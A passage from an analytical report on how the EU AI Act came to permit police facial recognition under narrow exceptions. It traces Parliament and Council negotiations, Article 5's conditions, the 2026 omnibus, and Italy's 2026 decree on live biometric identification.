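Parliament then adopted its position on the AI Act by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions. According to Agence Europe, Brando Benifei said afterwards that a very large majority of the EPP had supported it. The totals are consistent with this, since at most 28 EPP members voted against, but they do not show how many abstained.

Live facial recognition was one provision in a long law, and the EPP wanted much of the rest. Deirdre Clune, its lead negotiator, told Parliament that the law could become the de facto global approach to regulating AI. Voss was more critical, but he did not mention facial recognition. According to the European Parliament's transcript of the debate, he complained that fear had driven many of the proposals. He thanked colleagues for the compromise and said he hoped to use the trilogue to remove overlaps with other digital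 laws, ensure that the same rules applied across the EU and make compliance easier for small companies.

The EPP also had a tactical reason to vote in favour. Rejecting the report would have delayed the negotiations, and Tudorache had warned in May that Parliament could not risk having to start again after the 2024 elections. Approval opened the trilogue, where the Council would argue for exceptions much like the EPP's. Officials from four large member states had already told Politico that they would not accept a full ban.

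Benifei believed that the vote had strengthened Parliament's position against those governments. He also expected the EPP to return to the negotiations with "a more responsible attitude" and added, "We need them."

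## The exceptions in the 2024 law and their use since

On 8 December 2023, less than six months after Parliament voted for a full ban, its negotiators accepted a law with three exceptions for police. The member state governments had wanted such exceptions since 2022, and their demands largely explain the outcome.

### How the ban gave way

The Council presidency, which negotiates for the governments, described the talks to their ambassadors in *Analysis of the final compromise text with a view to agreement* (Council of the European Union, 2024). Four trilogues between June and October 2023 settled less controversial parts of the law but left the prohibitions and the police rules open. The ambassadors gave the presidency a revised mandate on 29 November and 1 December, and the final trilogue ran from 6 to 8 December. The compromise on live identification followed that mandate, so the governments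 had approved the exceptions before the final trilogue began.

The presidency was asking the ambassadors to endorse the deal, so it had reason to stress how much the governments had kept. The adopted wording shows that the governments had also made concessions since their general approach of December 2022. Threats to life had to be "imminent" again, and the clause no longer covered threats to health and critical infrastructure. Member states also lost the option to add offences with a maximum sentence of five years. Parliament probably contributed to these changes, because the two sides had used the earlier trilogues to explore compromises on the prohibitions.

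The note records two explicit trades, both about high-risk police systems in general. The governments kept several exemptions for police, including one that lets them test such systems in real conditions without prior authorisation. In return, they accepted supervision by data protection authorities or bodies meeting comparable conditions. The governments also kept an urgent procedure that lets police use a system before it has passed its conformity assessment, without a judge's permission, but they had to restore the Commission's control over such derogations. Parliament obtained bans on scraping faces from the internet to build databases, on emotion recognition at work and in schools, and on some predictive policing. The presidency did not present these bans as concessions made in return for the exceptions for live searches.

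It also did not attribute any part of the outcome to a political group. Axel Voss and Deirdre Clune negotiated for the EPP, and their group's known preferences may have made Parliament's delegation less willing to risk the whole law for a full ban. But the Council's position is enough to explain why the exceptions returned, since the governments had adopted wider ones six months before the EPP lost its vote. The EPP's defeat may have led to a stricter law, because Parliament would have had less to concede in exchange for safeguards if it had entered the talks with the EPP's exceptions.

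### What Article 5 allows

Article 5(1)(h) of Regulation 2024/1689, in the final text published by the Council of the European Union (2024), prohibits police use of real-time RBI in publicly accessible spaces unless it is "strictly necessary" for one of three purposes:

- a targeted search for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation, or a search for missing persons;
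- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to people's lives or physical safety, or a "genuine and present or genuine and foreseeable" threat of a terrorist attack;
- locating or identifying a person suspected of an offence listed in Annex II, if national law punishes it with a maximum sentence of at least four years.

The European Commission's *Annex II* lists 16 offences. They include terrorism, murder and grievous bodily injury, kidnapping, rape, armed robbery, human trafficking and the sexual exploitation of children. The list also includes drug trafficking, environmental crime, sabotage, and membership of a criminal organisation involved in any of the other offences. It does not include fraud, product piracy, corruption or money laundering.

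Under paragraph 2, police may use the system only "to confirm the identity of the specifically targeted individual", a limit that the Commission's draft did not contain. They therefore cannot scan a square to find out who is there, but the limit does not reduce the number of people they scan when looking for that person.

Police must also complete a fundamental rights impact assessment and register the system in an EU database before they can get authorisation. The assessment describes how and how often they will use the system, whom it is likely to affect, the risks to those people, human oversight and arrangements for complaints. It covers the first use of a system, and police may rely on an earlier assessment in similar cases. The Council's presidency called the assessment a "light version" that was relatively easy to comply with.

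Each search needs authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision is binding. In an urgent case, police may start without authorisation but must apply for it "without undue delay, at the latest within 24 hours". If the court or authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete all data and results. Police may also register the system late in an urgent case, but they must still carry out the impact assessment.

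Suppose a child disappears near a station at four in the afternoon, in a country whose law permits such searches. If the police have already assessed the system, they can load the child's photograph and start scanning at half past four. They must request authorisation by half past four the next day at the latest. This accommodates the EPP's argument that the first three hours matter most. But the 24-hour limit applies only to the request, and Article 5 sets no deadline for the authority to answer. A short search may be over before anyone outside the police has reviewed it, and a refusal can then only require them to delete the data.

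The police cannot arrest someone on an alert alone, because no decision with an adverse legal effect on a person may rest solely on the system's output. They must also notify the market surveillance authority and the data protection authority of each use. Those two authorities report to the Commission every year, including the number of requests that courts or administrative authorities decided and the results. The Commission then publishes aggregated figures without sensitive operational data. These figures should show whether any requests are refused, but Article 5 does not expressly require figures on how many searches found the right person.

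The exceptions apply only in member states that pass a law specifying the purposes and offences for which live searches are allowed. A state must notify the Commission of its law within 30 days of adopting it, and may adopt only some of the exceptions or set stricter rules. Where no such law exists, police are under the same absolute ban on live searches that Parliament wanted in 2023.

### The final exceptions compared with the EPP's

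The table compares the law with the earlier positions. The EPP column is based on press accounts of the group's amendments. According to Agence Europe, the amendments were meant to return to the Commission's provisions.

| | Commission draft, 2021 | EPP amendments, 2023 | Parliament's position, 2023 | Law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who the live ban covers | Police | Not reported | Everyone | Police |
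| Victims and missing people | Potential victims of crime, including missing children | Missing people, including children | No exception | Victims of three kinds of crime; any missing person |
| Threats | Imminent threat to life or safety; terrorist attack | Terrorist attack | No exception | Imminent threat to life or safety; genuine threat of a terrorist attack |
| Suspects | 32 offences; maximum sentence of at least 3 years | Crimes with a sentence of at least 3 years | No exception | 16 offences; maximum sentence of at least 4 years |
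| Who authorises a live search | Court or independent authority | Judge | Nobody | Court or independent authority |
| Urgent searches | Request during or after use, no deadline | Not reported | No exception | Request within 24 hours |
| Impact assessment before live use | No | Not reported | Not applicable | Yes |
| Recorded footage | No court permission | Serious crime and a judge's prior approval, under the April deal | Serious crime and a judge's prior approval | Any offence; authorisation within 48 hours, with an exemption |

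The law allows searches for missing people as broadly as the EPP's reported amendment, which Parliament had rejected by 32 votes. Unlike the Commission's draft, it does not require police to suspect a crime when someone is missing. But it covers fewer crime victims than the draft did, because victims of crimes other than abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation qualify only if they are also missing.

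The clause on threats is at least as wide as the amendment described in the press, which mentioned only terrorist attacks. The law could also let police look for an armed man who has just threatened to kill a former partner. Voss had spoken of "imminent threats" with terrorism as an example, so the group probably wanted to cover such cases. For terrorism, the law accepts a "foreseeable" threat, which need not be imminent. But the Commission's wording had referred to preventing a terrorist attack, without requiring a genuine threat.

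The law's exception for suspects is clearly narrower than the one in the EPP's amendment. It halves the list of offences and raises the sentence threshold by a year, which excludes the fraud and piracy cases that the EPP's arguments about children and terrorism did least to justify. The difference is even larger if the amendment covered every crime with a three-year sentence, as The Irish Times's description suggests. The law still covers drug trafficking and environmental crime, although a few hours' delay will often matter less in those cases than in a kidnapping.

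The law's safeguards are mostly stricter than those in the draft that the EPP wanted to restore, except on authorisation. According to press reports, the EPP's amendments provided for judicial approval, whereas the law also allows approval by an independent administrative authority. As the Commission had proposed, the law leaves private operators such as shops and stadiums outside the ban, which Parliament had wanted to extend to them. Data protection law still restricts what these operators may do.

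### Searches of recorded footage

Parliament lost more on post-RBI, which it had wanted to ban with one narrow exception. Article 26(10) instead treats these systems as high-risk and lets police use them to search for a person suspected or convicted of any criminal offence. Police must request authorisation, beforehand or within 48 hours, from a court or an administrative authority whose decision a court can review. If the request is rejected, they must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it.

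Police need no authorisation when they first identify a possible suspect, as long as they rely on verifiable, objective facts directly linked to the crime. This exemption probably covers one of the most useful kinds of search. If a shop's camera films a thief, detectives can compare the face with a database to obtain a name. They would need authorisation to then look for the suspect in footage from other cameras.

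The law forbids untargeted searches with no link to an offence, criminal proceedings, a genuine threat of a crime or a specific missing person. Police must document each use in the case file and report on their use every year. Member states may adopt stricter rules. These conditions, which the governments eventually accepted, go beyond the Commission's draft but are looser than the limits on recorded footage that the EPP had accepted in April 2023.

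Svenja Hahn, a German member of Renew, claimed that the drafting after the December deal weakened safeguards the negotiators had agreed. The Council of the European Union, however, said the technical work in January 2024 aligned the recitals with articles already agreed. Its summary of 26 January mentions the 48-hour rule and the administrative authority but not the exemption for initial identification. This omission does not prove Hahn right, because a short summary can leave out a detail that everyone had accepted. The January text cannot disprove her claim either, because it is a product of the drafting she criticised. A record of what the negotiators agreed on 8 December would be needed to settle the matter.

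### The vote of 13 March 2024

Parliament approved the law by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. According to the roll call, 153 EPP members voted in favour, one voted against, four abstained and 20 did not vote. The resolution stated that the new position replaced the amendments of June 2023. This formally ended Parliament's support for a full ban.

The groups that had defended the ban mostly accepted the compromise too. No S&D member voted against it, and 58 of the 64 Greens/EFA members who took part supported it. Only The Left mostly opposed it, by 21 votes to four with four abstentions. The vote covered the whole law, so it does not show what members thought of the exceptions. The EPP's votes were not decisive at this stage, because the law would still have passed by 370 to 203 if all 158 EPP members who took part had voted against it.

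### The ban in force and the 2026 omnibus

The prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. On 4 February, the Commission published the *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), which explain how it interprets Article 5. The guidelines are not binding, as the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, notes in *Prohibited practices*, and authorities have to assess each case on its facts.

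According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, authorities have had the power to enforce the bans since 2 August 2025. About a year after the bans took effect, the Forum knew of no announced enforcement action over any prohibited practice, and it described responsibility as scattered among many national authorities. The lack of cases might mean that police are complying or, equally, that nobody is checking.

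In 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through the digital omnibus, a package meant to simplify its digital rules. The amended Article 5 adds bans on AI systems that generate certain sexual material, but leaves unchanged the wording that limits live searches to confirming the identity of a specifically targeted person. *Il Grande Fratello d'Italia* (Padella, 2026) reports that the omnibus took effect on 27 July and postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027. Article 26(10) is one of those obligations, so the EU requirement to request authorisation for searches of recorded footage (post-RBI) appears to be postponed too. National law and the data protection rules for police still apply in the meantime. The delay should not free police from the impact assessment for live searches, because Article 5 makes that a condition of authorisation.

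The EPP supported the postponement for other reasons. In the EPP Group's *Agreement reached* (2026), published on 7 May, Arba Kokalari said that the group's biggest priority was to give companies more time and cut red tape. Kokalari, one of the two EPP members who had voted against the committee report in 2023, was now negotiating for the internal market committee. Voss welcomed the "regulatory pause" and the ban on apps that generate nude images of people. He said negotiators had been careful to regulate harmful applications rather than the technology itself, but neither he nor Kokalari mentioned biometric identification.

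### Italy's decree

Italy took up the option of a national law on 24 June 2026, when its government sent a draft decree, *Atto del Governo n. 418* (2026), to the Chamber of Deputies. The draft covered live identification to prevent crimes and find people, as well as facial recognition after an offence. The government told parliament that police could use live identification only in exceptional cases, for a limited time and with prior judicial authorisation. Critics who submitted written evidence wanted to delete the article on live searches.

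On 30 July, a Commission spokesperson said facial recognition in publicly accessible spaces was a prohibited practice and described the prohibition as "a clear ban". The spokesperson added that the Commission did not have all the details and was not prejudging the Italian case, according to Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, Ue* (2026). Sources in the prime minister's office replied that Italy would continue to respect EU law, and the Chamber's EU affairs committee postponed its vote on the draft.

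The remark was a warning, not a finding that Italy had broken the law. As quoted, it omitted the exceptions, which *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (Magenta, 2026) listed the next day. The draft's legality depended on whether it stayed within them. Padella, a critic of the decree, found Brussels's objections paradoxical because the omnibus had weakened the AI Act only days earlier.

The Council of Ministers gave final approval on 4 August, under powers delegated by a 2025 law, according to noze's *Italian AI Act decrees*. Sky TG24's *Riconoscimento facciale, il governo approva il decreto. Cosa cambia* (2026) reports that the government kept the basic design but added checks by both a prosecutor and a judge, ruled out a permanent biometric archive and strengthened the role of the data protection authority. Francesco Paolo Sisto, the deputy justice minister, said that the division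 of work between prosecutor and judge would depend partly on urgency. This division matters because a prosecutor directs the investigation, so a judge is the more independent check.

The decree lets police keep video of squares, stadiums and marches but not process faces in advance. They may run facial recognition on the stored images only after an offence, and must delete the images after seven days. Vinciguerra (2026), in *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto*, reports that police may use such a search only to confirm the identity of someone already under suspicion, not to look for a suspect in large image archives. If so, Italy's rule is stricter than the EU law, which lets police make an initial identification without any authorisation. A protester may still object that the police can store footage of a peaceful march for a week in case someone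 commits a crime there.

The decree also divided the governing coalition. Forza Italia, whose MEPs sit in the EPP Group, argued for a week with Fratelli d'Italia, the prime minister's party, before they compromised. Vinciguerra does not explain what each party wanted, so the dispute is weak evidence of the EPP's current view of live identification.

By 1 October, less than two months after the approval, McConvey reported that Italy had switched on real-time facial recognition. Article 5 requires the Italian police to notify two authorities of each live search. The Commission must also receive an annual report with the number of authorisation decisions and their results. Those figures would be the first official indication of whether Italian prosecutors and judges reject any requests.
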